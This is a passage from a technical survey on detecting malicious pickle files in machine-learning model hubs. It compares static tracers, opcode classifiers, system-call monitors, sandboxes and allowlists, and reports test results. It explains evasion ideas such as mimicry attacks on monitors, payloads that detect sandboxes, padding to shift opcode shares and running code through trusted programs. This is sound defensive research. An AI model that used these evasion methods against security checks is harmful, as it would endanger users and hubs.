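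The other problem was that a scanner doesn't need a proof. A random combination of true and false satisfies a three-part clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions for n variables is

2ⁿ × (7/8)⁶ⁿ ≈ 0.9ⁿ

With 100 variables, this is about 1 in 50,000. A scanner that recognises such a formula can therefore assume it has no solution and almost always be right. Sheridan and Sherr designed a fast test that does this. It recognises all the formulas from their own method, and they calculated that it would wrongly dismiss a solvable formula less than six times in a million. The test assumes that random formulas can be told apart from other kinds. Their experiments supported this assumption, but they could not prove it.

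A scanner can also treat the disguise itself as suspicious, because programs altered by Moser and colleagues' tool contain many return instructions but no calls. But some legitimate software uses the same kind of disguise, so this would cause false positives, as with packers. Moser and colleagues preferred to run the program and watch what it does. Cohen had warned that this isn't perfect either, because a program may do harm only when it receives a particular input.

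In all these cases, detection became much easier once the scanner could make a few harmless mistakes. Evans (2017) similarly argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that researchers have to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

### Tracing a pickle file

Cohen's program P has to ask the detector a question and then choose between two actions. Pickle opcodes can't express that choice, so a scanner can trace a pickle from beginning to end without running it:

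1. Read the next opcode.
2. If it puts data on the stack, put the same data on an imitation stack.
3. If it imports a callable, write down the name, but don't import anything.
4. If it calls something, write down the callable and its arguments, and put a placeholder such as "result of call 1" on the imitation stack.
5. Repeat until STOP.

A pickle file has only one execution path, so the trace always ends. The opaque constants that defeated the detectors in 2007 need loops and arithmetic, which pickle opcodes lack. Ohayon and colleagues count 68 opcodes, and only a handful import or call anything.

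Tracing also works on real models. Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to try to trace the models in the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that contained only pickle models. They could download and trace the models in 1,426 of them. These models used only 36 different callables beyond those that PyTorch's restricted loader already permits. The list of what harmless pickles import is therefore quite short, at least for popular models.

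Python's *"Executable documentation" for the pickle module* describes a group of opcodes that refer to an object by a number in a registry on the machine that loads the file, so the object's name does not appear in the pickle. A scanner without that registry can't identify the object, but it can report that the file uses such a number.

### When a trace is not enough

A trace can fail to identify a callable if the file computes the callable's name. The pickle machine puts the result of each call back on the stack, and some import opcodes read the name from the stack. In the following harmless example, `textkit` is an invented library with a function `join` that joins two pieces of text.

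| Step | Stack when Python loads the file | Stack in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Push the text "builtins" | "builtins" | "builtins" |
| Import `join` from `textkit` | "builtins", `join` | "builtins", `join` |
| Push the pair ("com", "plex") | "builtins", `join`, ("com", "plex") | "builtins", `join`, ("com", "plex") |
| Call `join` | "builtins", "complex" | "builtins", result of call 1 |
| Import the callable named on the stack | `complex` | unknown callable from `builtins` |

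The trace still reaches the end and shows that a name is missing. Python's own saving routine writes callable names as fixed text, so a computed name is suspicious in itself. A scanner that reports every import it can't resolve should therefore produce few false positives. The danger is that a scanner will silently skip such an import because it has no name to compare with its blocklist.

The other problem is harder to notice, because the trace can be complete and still not reveal what the file does. Suppose that an invented library `mathkit` has a function `calculate`, which takes a formula as text:

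| Step | Stack in the trace |
|---|---|
| Import `calculate` from `mathkit` | `calculate` |
| Push the text "2 + 3" in a one-item tuple | `calculate`, ("2 + 3",) |
| Call `calculate` | result of call 1 |

When Python loads this file, the result is 5. The trace contains every name and argument. But if `calculate` runs its text as Python code, the same three steps can run any program, and the pickle doesn't show whether `calculate` does this. The scanner would have to examine the library, then analyse the text as a program. That program can have loops and conditions, so Cohen's proof applies to it.

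Trail of Bits worked out what a callable must not do if a file that imports it is to be safe. Trail of Bits gives four conditions:

- It can't run code in any form, directly or indirectly.
- It can't read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It can't import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already loaded.
- It can't load further serialised data, such as a second pickle inside the first.

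`join` meets these conditions, but the file in the first example also imports something that the scanner can't check. `calculate` fails the first condition if it treats its text as Python code. If every import has a fixed name and meets all four conditions, the trace should include everything dangerous that the file can do. Kellas and colleagues are a little more cautious about lists of permitted callables in general, because an attacker might combine permitted callables harmfully, although they knew of no attack that did.

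Many harmless models don't meet the conditions. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of a common file of training settings that uses a Python function to fetch an object's attribute by name. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous. A scanner that looks only at the function's name has to accept both uses or reject both.

### Learning from examples

Antivirus firms faced the same problem with features that occur in both harmless and malicious programs, and many of them turned to machine learning. A classifier learns from examples of both kinds of program which combinations of features distinguish them. Nobody has to specify what malware looks like, but how well the classifier works depends heavily on the examples.

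*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani et al., 2020) tested whether classifiers could detect packed malware using features that a scanner can read without running the program. Packing did not remove all the useful information, so the classifiers could still separate many malicious programs from harmless ones. But what they learned was not necessarily related to what the programs did. They performed poorly on packers missing from the training data and on malware that the researchers had altered to mislead them. Careless training also produced many false positives, because a classifier can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware if most of the packed files in its training data are malicious.

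### How SafePickle classifies models

Ohayon and colleagues built SafePickle, which applies machine learning to pickles. It extracts the opcodes without running them and calculates each opcode's share of the total. In the five-line program that builds 3+0j, each of the five opcodes has a share of 20%. The classifier receives only these shares, with no names or arguments.

The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious. To label them, they converted each pickle into equivalent Python code and inspected it. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. After training it only on their own files, they also ran it on the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled. PickleBall in the table is the restricted loader that Kellas and colleagues built.

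| Tool | Own collection: malicious caught | Own collection: harmless passed | Second collection: malicious caught | Second collection: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle | 87.5% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 0% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| ClamAV | 3.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 99.2% |
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 92.8% |
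| PickleBall | not tested | not tested | 100% | 79.8% |

Ohayon and colleagues summarise such results with the F1 score, which takes account of both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false positives)

The SafePickle paper reports an F1 of 90.01% for its scanner on its own collection, against 7.23% for ClamAV and 62.75% for Fickling, the lowest and highest scores among the existing scanners. These figures are not comparable, because SafePickle's appears to average the F1 for malicious files with the F1 for harmless ones, while the others count only malicious files. SafePickle's rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it caught 14 malicious files, missed 2 and raised 4 false alarms. Those counts give an F1 of 82.4% (28/34) for malicious files and 97.7% for harmless ones, which average to 90.01%. On malicious files alone, SafePickle still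 beats Fickling, by 82.4% to 62.75%.

The result is also imprecise because the test included only 16 malicious files. If SafePickle catches 14 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

The zeros in the table are another reason for caution. PickleScan flagged all 648 harmless files in the first collection but only about 7% of those in the second. Perhaps the researchers drew the first collection largely from files that scanners had already flagged, which would make any scanner with a similar blocklist look useless. VirusTotal's detection rate was low because the researchers looked up only the hash of each file, so malware that nobody had uploaded before counted as a miss.

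Fickling's results in Ohayon and colleagues' test also differ greatly from those reported by its developer, Trail of Bits. In Trail of Bits' test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by adding payloads to harmless ones. It also tested Fickling's allowlist, whereas Ohayon and colleagues appear to have tested the older rule-based warnings.

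### Results on the second collection

SafePickle did much worse on the second collection, which is a better guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar files. It wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless models, compared with 3% in the first test. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81.22%, ahead of PickleBall's 76.09%. But if the collection contained 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, as they state, SafePickle caught about 76, missed 6 and raised about 100 false alarms, which gives an F1 of only about 59%. PickleScan, a simple blocklist, scored 86.79%, higher than both SafePickle and PickleBall.

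When the researchers trained SafePickle on part of the second collection instead, it again passed about 96% of the harmless files. The method can therefore learn either collection, but training on one did not transfer well to the other. Aghakhani and colleagues saw similarly poor transfer to unfamiliar packers.

SafePickle did better on two small sets of difficult files. It detected the payload in all nine of the unusual containers that the researchers recreated from Liu and colleagues' study. This mostly tests whether a scanner can open the container, an ability that PickleScan's developers could add without machine learning. SafePickle also caught all five samples in a set of real malware, four of which came from the nullifAI case. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four of the five.

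### Ageing and deliberate evasion

Antivirus firms had to keep updating their detectors because malware changed. A classifier has the same problem, and harmless files change too. Python's developers occasionally add opcodes to the pickle format, although existing ones keep their meaning, and new versions of AI libraries save different objects. A classifier trained on this year's models may therefore misclassify next year's harmless models. Ohayon and colleagues did not train SafePickle on older files and test it on newer ones, so their results don't show how quickly its accuracy would decline. They suggest retraining it regularly.

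The researchers also did not test files in which an attacker had adapted the mix of opcodes to mislead the classifier, and they list this as future work. Cohen described the basic difficulty in 1984. If a detector reports a program when a measurement passes a threshold, an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

A scanner that relies on opcode shares may be easy to evade. Suppose an attacker adds a five-opcode payload to a harmless model with 10,000 opcodes. No opcode's share then changes by more than about 0.05 percentage points. SafePickle's detection rate suggests that known malicious files differ from harmless ones by more than this, perhaps because many of them contain little besides the payload. Attackers have had no reason to imitate a real model's opcode mix, since the scanners now in use don't measure it.

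Some files would defeat the method even with unlimited training data. Python's `complex` also accepts a number written as text, so a pickle can call it with "3+0j". If an attacker replaces `complex` with a dangerous callable and the text with a script, the opcodes and their shares stay the same. A classifier that receives only the shares must give both files the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Ohayon and colleagues suggest combining SafePickle with a rule-based scanner. A scanner that checks names could tell these two files apart if the dangerous callable is on its list.

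## Watching what a file does when it runs

An attacker can hide a program's code in many ways, but the program still has to do something harmful when it runs. Behavioural detection judges a file by what it does. Most harmful actions require a system call, a request to the operating system to do something such as open a file or connect to another computer. Even ACG, the virus that rewrote all its instructions, had to make such requests to DOS.

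### Three ways to watch a program

A behaviour blocker runs on the user's computer and intervenes when a program tries something suspicious, such as changing another program's file. It can stop malware that nobody has seen before. But Ször and Ferrie wrote in 2001 that behaviour blocking had never become as popular as virus scanning. Some old DOS viruses had beaten it, and it needed more work before it suited Windows. They disagreed with people who concluded from this that the method was useless.

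The main difficulty is that harmless programs do many of the same things as malware. An installer changes program files, and a backup tool reads every document on the computer. A blocker that stops all such actions breaks ordinary software, while one that asks the user depends on someone who usually can't tell whether the action is normal. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that even two text editors may use different files for their own purposes. File access that is normal for one would be suspicious for the other, so a general rule can't cover both.

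A sandbox can let the program run because the machine is isolated and holds nothing of value. The sandbox records what happens, and a person or another program judges the record. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes how hard it is to choose how long to wait. A short run may end before the malware has done anything, while a long one leaves time for fewer files. At two minutes per file, one machine can run 720 files a day. At 40 minutes, the limit that Mantovani and colleagues set in their study of packers, it can run only 36.

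Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing if it is. A freshly installed machine with no documents or browsing history is an obvious sign, so researchers add both to make the sandbox look used.

Endpoint monitoring records what programs do on the computers people work on, for as long as the programs run. It typically sends the events to a central system, where software and analysts look for suspicious combinations, such as a word processor starting a command line that then downloads a program. This avoids the sandbox's time limit and artificial environment, but the malware is already running on a real machine by the time it is detected.

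### Learning what is normal

Someone has to decide which actions are suspicious. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed to learn this from examples of normal behaviour. They recorded the system calls of a program while nobody was attacking it, and noted which calls followed each other at short distances. Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, read, close. If the monitor looks two places ahead, it stores the following:

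| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | read |
| read | read or close | close |

Suppose an attacker takes over the program and makes it call open, read, connect, and close, in that order. Three of the five pairs in this trace are not in the table: connect two places after open, connect directly after read, and close directly after connect. The mismatch is 3/5, or 60%.

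Forrest and colleagues tested the idea mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages designed to cover as many normal situations as possible, and these produced over 1.5 million system calls. Sendmail's behaviour was very regular, and almost all the pairs appeared within the first 3,000 calls. With windows of six calls, the finished table had only about 1,500 entries. The researchers then compared other traces with their records of normal behaviour.

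| Trace | Mismatch, windows of six calls |
|---|---|
| Other common programs, such as a web server | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Successful attacks on sendmail | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Successful attack on lpr, a printing program, compared with its own record | 1.4% |
| Failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts that forwarded mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

Every attack deviated from normal, and the method used no prior information about any of them. But the forwarding loop, a harmless mistake, deviated more than some of the attacks did, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. The researchers reported the percentages without choosing a threshold.

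### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked how an attacker could evade a monitor that had learned which sequences of system calls were normal. They assumed the attacker could find out how the monitor worked and roughly what it had learned, because the same software behaves much the same on different machines. The attacker could then look for a harmful sequence of calls that the monitor would accept as normal. They called this a mimicry attack.

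Almost all such monitors ignored the arguments of system calls, so the sequence open, read, read, close in the example above looks normal whether the program opens one of its own files or the system's password file. An attacker can also add calls that have no effect, such as reading zero bytes, until the sequence matches one the monitor treats as normal. Polymorphic viruses pad their code with do-nothing instructions in the same way. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call can serve as padding, and they used these methods to alter an existing attack so that pH, a monitor developed from Forrest's work, no longer detected it.

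However, mimicry is limited to calls the program normally makes. Filler can help an attacker use one of those calls in an unfamiliar place, but if the program never connects to the network, any connection will stand out. Mimicry is therefore harder against software with a small range of normal actions, especially if the monitor also checks arguments.

### Inspecting a script just before it runs

System calls reveal little about a script's purpose until it acts. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface, introduced with Windows 10, lets antivirus software check the script earlier. Before PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, runs a script, it uses the interface to send the text to the installed antivirus product, which can block the script. If the script decodes a second script and tries to run it, PowerShell sends the decoded text too. A script must be decoded before PowerShell can run it,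 however many times the attacker has encoded it.

Python has had a similar feature, proposed in PEP 578, since version 3.8. Monitoring software can register an audit hook, a function that Python calls before certain sensitive operations. These include the lookups that a pickle causes, turning text into executable code, opening files, starting other programs and connecting to the network. The hook can record the operation or stop it by raising an error.

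HiddenLayer described three disguised pickles from 2022. A hook could have read the scripts in them just before Python ran them, and any further encoded Python inside those scripts once Python tried to run it. But these payloads also contained machine code, and Python raises no events for what machine code does by itself.

An audit hook runs inside the program it monitors, where a malicious pickle can also run code. Python's manual warns that audit hooks are not a sandbox and that malicious code can disable hooks added from Python. Hooks added in C before Python starts are harder to remove. A system-call monitor can run outside the program, so the pickle's code can't simply switch it off.

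### Models have less reason to act

Digregorio and colleagues argue that behavioural detection suits models better than ordinary software. Ordinary programs can differ in almost everything they do, whereas PyTorch models all load through PyTorch's own code, which reads a file and fills memory with numbers. Loading shouldn't require starting a program or contacting a server. The researchers therefore listed the expected actions once for each framework (a library for building and running models, such as PyTorch) and each phase, such as loading or inference (using the model to produce an answer).

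To make the lists, they generated 600 harmless models and took about 1,000 more from Hugging Face, ran them, and recorded their actions. An analyst checked each new kind of action, which took between ten minutes and three hours. The final lists for five combinations of framework and phase each had between 4 and 21 entries, with only 27 different entries in total. Their tool, RE-MOAT, reports any action that isn't on the list. It also checks an action's arguments, so it can distinguish reading the model from reading the password file.

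They then used RE-MOAT to load 77,974 PyTorch and Keras model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that all were malicious, with payloads ranging from running commands to opening reverse shells. A general behaviour blocker could hardly monitor tens of thousands of different programs without a false alarm. However, nobody inspected the files that RE-MOAT passed, so this scan doesn't show how many malicious files it missed. The researchers also excluded 10,815 files, 12% of those they had collected, because the files needed libraries that weren't installed. A hub would have to treat such files as unscanned, or attackers could escape the check by requiring an unusual library.

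RE-MOAT also detected all 31 attacks that the researchers built or adapted from known vulnerabilities. A blocklist of callables would be little use against some of them. Four, for example, used legitimate TensorFlow operations to read files or contact a server during inference. By watching harmless models, the researchers also discovered that a component of the Keras library loaded a second model in a less secure format, even when the user had turned on safe mode. The Keras developers confirmed the problem, which they already knew about.

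### ModelTracer

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli built an earlier tool, ModelTracer, for a 2024 study of models on Hugging Face, which Digregorio and colleagues describe as the first large study of its kind. ModelTracer traces both Python and the operating system while a model loads, and checks for actions on a short blocklist, such as opening a network connection, starting a program or changing a file's permissions. This is a simpler rule than RE-MOAT's, which uses allowlists.

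Later researchers tested ModelTracer on other collections. The first two rows of the table cover the same 334 files from Kellas and colleagues' collection. In the second row, Digregorio and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if it could harm the computer.

| Test | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Digregorio and colleagues, nearly all original labels | 1 of 254 | 38 of 80 |
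| Digregorio and colleagues, stricter definition | 1 of 275 | 17 of 59 |
| Nambiar and colleagues | 0 of 2,025 | 265 of 2,025 |

The last row comes from *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026), which states that ModelTracer has a high rate of false positives, although it produced none in that paper's own test. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) states that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged in the original study were harmless.

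These figures can all be right because malicious models are rare. In the scan with RE-MOAT, about one file in 3,400 was malicious. At that ratio, a tool that wrongly flags one harmless model in 650 would produce about five false reports for every correct one, so roughly 84% of its reports would be false. Testing the same tool on 254 harmless models would usually reveal no errors.

The one false positive in the tests by Digregorio and colleagues occurred because ModelTracer attributed a library's behavior to the model. The model needed a library, which loaded another library, which briefly opened a network socket. RE-MOAT loads the libraries first and starts recording only when the model itself begins to load.

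### Learning from popular models

Nambiar and colleagues returned to Forrest's idea and trained a classifier on normal behaviour. Their tool, DynaHug, loads models made for one task, such as generating text, and counts each type of system call. It trains on the models with the most likes on Hugging Face, which are less likely to be malicious, and flags any model whose counts differ too much from theirs. They compared DynaHug with several other tools, including two language models given the same system-call records.

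| Tool | Harmless models flagged, of 2,025 | Malicious models missed, of 2,025 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHug | 1 | 14 |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 265 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 221 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 1,337 | 15 |
| PickleScan | 0 | 958 |
| Fickling | 2,025 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. DynaHug's score is impressive, but 2,000 of the 2,025 malicious models were popular models to which the researchers had added one of 84 payloads. Half of these used callables from obscure Python packages that blocklists don't contain, which explains most of PickleScan's misses.

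The order of the calls was central to Forrest's method but helped DynaHug less. Adding pairs of consecutive calls to the counts reduced the number of malicious models it missed from 14 to one, but increased the number of harmless models it flagged from one to 33.

DynaHug did badly on unfamiliar files. Ali and Case ran it on 336 files from Kellas and colleagues' collection, and it flagged all of them, including the 252 harmless ones. They blame its training on text-generation models, which made models for other tasks look abnormal. Differences between the two test machines may have contributed, because the number of system calls also depends on the hardware and installed software. SafePickle, which learned from opcodes, had similar trouble with the same collection.

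DynaHug is also vulnerable to one of Wagner and Soto's attacks because it ignores the arguments to calls. A payload that only reads and writes a few files makes the same kinds of calls as an ordinary model load.

### Payloads that wait until someone uses the model

ModelTracer and DynaHug monitor a model only while it loads. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which also runs the model. ModelShield works out what type of input the model takes and generates some, such as a random image or a string of tokens. It labels every system call with the operation that caused it, even if the model starts other programs, and compares the results with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. The pattern for stealing a password file, for example, matches only if the model reads the file, connects to an outside address and sends about as many bytes as it read.

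They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. The payload ran during loading in 22 of them and only during inference in the other 19, so a trace that stopped after loading would have missed almost half.

Even if a pickle delays its payload in this way, the file contains the name of the dangerous callable from the start, so a scanner that reads the pickle can still report it.

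Of the 41 models that ModelShield had found, ModelScan caught 12, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 38. The comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any models that ModelShield missed. In a fairer test on 10,000 of the models, Ali and Case checked by hand the 565 that at least one static scanner had flagged. Only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the other three, two crashed the loading software before the payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

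Only two of the 41 models were what Ali and Case call real-world malware. One sent information about the victim's computer to outside servers. The other opened a reverse shell, and people downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield found it. None of Hugging Face's scanners had reported it. Its description suggested about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 KB. The attacker used an old PyTorch archive format, one of the routes past scanners that Liu and colleagues described. Ali and Case believe this is the first known attack to use that format.

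They also tested ModelShield on 29 examples of published evasion methods, including unlisted callables, unusual archives and the TensorFlow attacks. ModelShield detected all 29, while PickleScan detected 14. The 25 pickle-based examples all carried the same kind of payload, which tried to read a private key. The packaging therefore made no difference to whether ModelShield detected the payload, but the test doesn't show that it can recognise every kind of harm.

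### Malicious files that do nothing harmful

ModelShield had no false positives on Kellas and colleagues' collection, but it missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Ali and Case examined each of the 37 missed files.

| Why ModelShield reported nothing | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload ran but did no harm, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The payload needed Windows or a package that wasn't installed | 9 |
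| The payload was broken or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The file contained no payload | 1 |

Many of the 23 were probably made by researchers or attackers to show that a pickle could run code. Digregorio and colleagues also had to decide whether such files were malicious, and decided they weren't. RE-MOAT made no errors on this collection under their definition, but it missed 21 of 80 when the labels were nearly the same as the original ones.

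Whether these count as misses depends on what the scanner is for. A user who loads a file that prints a message isn't harmed. But the same file with a different argument could delete the user's documents, and a hub may want to know that someone is uploading such tests. A behavioural scanner reports only what a file did in one run, so a blocklist of callables can reveal capabilities that the run didn't show. PickleScan caught 79 of the 84 files, but it also flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones.

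The nine files in the second row are more worrying, because they might have worked on somebody else's computer. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five files that needed them. The other four needed Windows, and ModelShield runs only on Linux.

### The cost of running every model

ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds each. PickleScan's median was 0.07 seconds. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. If each of Hugging Face's roughly 3.27 million public repositories held one model, one copy would take about 670 days to scan them all, and a hundred copies would take about a week. A large hub could manage this, and after the first scan it would only have to run new and changed files.

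Hubs already hold the files, but anyone else would have to download them first. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a scan of 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets from Hugging Face, totaling 179.4 TB. At one gigabyte per second, the download alone would take about two days.

Large models are harder to run and observe. ModelShield accepted files only up to 5 GB and ran on machines with 16 GB of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with nine billion weights needs 18 GB just to hold them. RE-MOAT's large scan skipped files over 16 GiB and covered only loading. Digregorio and colleagues found that the extra time for tracing a load grows with the size of the file, because reading more data takes more system calls. Inference is different because it is mostly arithmetic, which needs no system calls.

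If a scanner has a size limit, such as Hugging Face's reported 2 GB limit on virus scans, an attacker can avoid it by making the file larger. The pickle is usually a small part of a PyTorch file, so a sandbox could perhaps run it with dummy weights. This would use much less memory, but a payload could check for the dummy weights and do nothing if it found them.

### What a clean trace leaves open

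A sandbox records one run on one machine. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may wait for a particular input, machine or date. Pickle opcodes can't express such a condition, but the Python code they start can. A random image is unlikely to trigger a payload that waits for a particular picture, and trying more inputs helps only if one of them triggers it.

A payload can also check whether it is being monitored. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that RE-MOAT would withstand this, and Nambiar and colleagues assume that attackers don't try it. That assumption seems reasonable so far, since Digregorio and colleagues know of no malicious model that has done so. But attackers have had little reason to try, because few people run models in sandboxes before using them. PC malware began evading sandboxes once antivirus firms relied on them.

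Some attacks don't require the model to do anything suspicious. Wagner and Soto noted that an intruder who controlled a mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in some messages without making any unusual system call. A language model that gives dangerous instructions poses a similar problem. In a sandbox, the Mir2k models would have loaded normally and produced text, and nobody would have copied the command. Even a sandbox that searched the output for commands would have found nothing before the attacker changed the templates.

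Endpoint monitoring has a better chance here, because the user or an AI agent runs the command on a monitored computer. Extracting a program from the end of a model file and starting it is unusual, whoever typed the command. But the monitor can no longer rely on the narrow range of actions that a model needs. Developers and AI agents legitimately download files and start programs all day, so the monitor faces the same problem as the behaviour blockers on PCs.

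## Letting only approved code run

Application allowlisting lets a program run only if it is on a list of permitted programs, so it doesn't need to recognise malware. Rewriting or packing malware doesn't help an attacker, because the new version isn't on the list either. The difficulty is in deciding what belongs on the list and keeping it correct as software changes.

### How a computer recognises an approved program

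NIST's 2015 *Guide to Application Whitelisting* compares several kinds of rule. The main ones identify a program by its path (the folder it is in), its hash, or its publisher, which the computer reads from the file's digital signature. Suppose a company uses version 4.1 of Ledger, an accounting program from Example Ltd (both names are invented).

| Rule | What may run | When version 4.2 arrives | Main weakness |
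|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Any program in the Ledger folder | It runs | So does anything else that someone puts in the folder |
| Hash | Only the exact file that the company checked | The computer refuses it until someone adds the new hash | Every update means more work |
| Publisher | Ledger 4.1 or later, with Example Ltd's digital signature | It runs | So does malware, if an attacker steals the key that makes the digital signature |

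NIST considers a combination of publisher and hash rules the most accurate, but warns that maintaining them can be a heavy burden.

Microsoft's AppLocker, which arrived with Windows 7, offers all three kinds of rule. Its default rules permit every program in the Windows and Program Files folders, on the assumption that ordinary users can't put files there. But they can put files in some folders inside the Windows folder, so a careful administrator has to add exceptions.

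App Control for Business, Microsoft's newer and stricter system, can also approve whatever a company's software distribution tool installs. Administrators then don't have to approve every update, but anyone who controls the tool can use it to get their own code approved.

### Results in practice

The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, includes allowlisting in the Essential Eight, its list of basic defences. It estimated that four measures together would have stopped the techniques used in at least 85% of the intrusions it dealt with in 2011. The four were allowlisting, updating applications promptly, doing the same for operating systems, and controlling administrator accounts more tightly. The estimate comes from the agency that recommends the measures, and it doesn't show how much allowlisting contributes on its own.

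Few organisations keep all of this up. When Australia's National Audit Office examined seven government agencies in 2013–14, none fully complied with the four mandatory measures. In 2024 only 15% of Australian government bodies reported reaching the second of three maturity levels on all eight measures, down from 25% a year earlier, before the requirements became stricter.

An organisation that uses allowlisting can also leave large gaps. At the lowest maturity level, the rules have to cover only staff computers. The second level adds internet-facing servers, and the third adds all other servers. Some organisations never leave audit mode, so unapproved programs still run.

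### Approved programs that run other code

An attacker can get around an allowlist by using an approved program to run code that the list doesn't cover. Windows includes or supports many programs that can do this, such as tools for building and debugging software. An attacker who can start one of them may be able to give it malicious code in a text file. The computer lets the program run because it is on the list.

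Microsoft publishes a list of several dozen legitimate programs with this problem, most of them its own, and recommends that companies using App Control block any they don't need. The Essential Eight requires these blocks from its second maturity level. An allowlist that permits everything from Microsoft therefore also needs a blocklist, which, like other blocklists, grows when researchers find something it has missed.

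In *Survivalism*, a 2021 study of 31.8 million malware samples, Barr-Smith and colleagues measured how often malware uses programs already on a Windows computer. The average across their collections was 9.4%, and the rate among samples from groups that specialise in long, targeted attacks was 26.3%. The study didn't test allowlists, and an allowlist would have stopped most of these samples because they were themselves unapproved programs. But it shows that the attackers most likely to encounter an allowlist already know how to use trusted programs.

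### When an attacker compromises the approver

Bit9 sold allowlisting software, and its customers' computers trusted any program with Bit9's digital signature. In February 2013 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that intruders had broken into the company and used its key to sign malware. Bit9 said the attackers had signed 32 malicious files and that three customers were affected. The company had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers.

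The attack succeeded even though the customers' allowlists worked as designed. A publisher rule lets one decision cover thousands of files, so a single stolen signing key can defeat the rule on every computer that uses it.

### PyTorch's list of permitted callables

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler applies the same idea to the callables that a pickle imports. PyTorch added it as an option in version 1.13 in late 2022 and made it the default about two years later in version 2.6.

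Trail of Bits at first doubted loaders that restrict what a pickle can import. Its *Never a dill moment* (2021) reported that none of the AI libraries it inspected had such restrictions, and added that these protections "can almost always be circumvented". *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) still called restricted loaders "not a foolproof solution". The firm changed its approach in 2025, when it added an allowlist to Fickling. By then it had worked out what a callable must be unable to do to be listed.

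Even a sound list can fail if the code that enforces it has a flaw. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw that let a specially made file run code even with weights-only loading turned on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6, which made weights-only loading the default, also fixed the flaw. The people at risk therefore included users of older versions who had turned the protection on themselves.

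The more common problem is that the list blocks harmless models. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues traced, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's default list would block. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month. Users can add callables to the list, but Kellas and colleagues point out that users must work out for themselves which ones are safe.

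Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the protection off. The flair library does this in its own loading code because its models need callables that PyTorch doesn't permit, so its users may not realise that they are loading models without the restriction. Switching it off unblocks every callable, whereas a PC administrator can approve one extra program and still block all the other unapproved ones.

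### A list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a suitable list for each library automatically. Before anyone loads a model, it analyzes the library's source code to determine which callables a model of a given class should need. The reasoning is that a harmless pickle only has to rebuild an object and the objects inside it, so any callable not needed for that is suspect.

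Suppose an invented library saves its models as objects of the class `Classifier`. PickleBall starts with that class and follows the references:

| Class | What the source code shows | What PickleBall adds to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `Classifier` | It holds an object of class `Labels` and one of class `Tensor` | The file may import `Classifier` |
| `Labels` | It holds only text | The file may import `Labels` |
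| `Tensor` | Python rebuilds it by calling the function `read_weights` | The file may import and call `read_weights` |

The policy treats imports and calls separately. For instance, a pickle can import `Labels` to create an empty object of that class, but it can't call `Labels` as a function with arguments the attacker chooses.

If a file requests a callable outside the policy, PickleBall keeps loading the file but substitutes an inert placeholder, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. This matters because analysis of Python source code is imprecise, and many models contain leftovers from training, such as settings for the training software, that aren't needed to use the model.

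The resulting policies are still much broader than necessary. They permit 767 to 1,816 imports per library, although the models the researchers examined used at most 63. The policies are tighter for calls, which are more dangerous, and permit only 61 to 64 functions.

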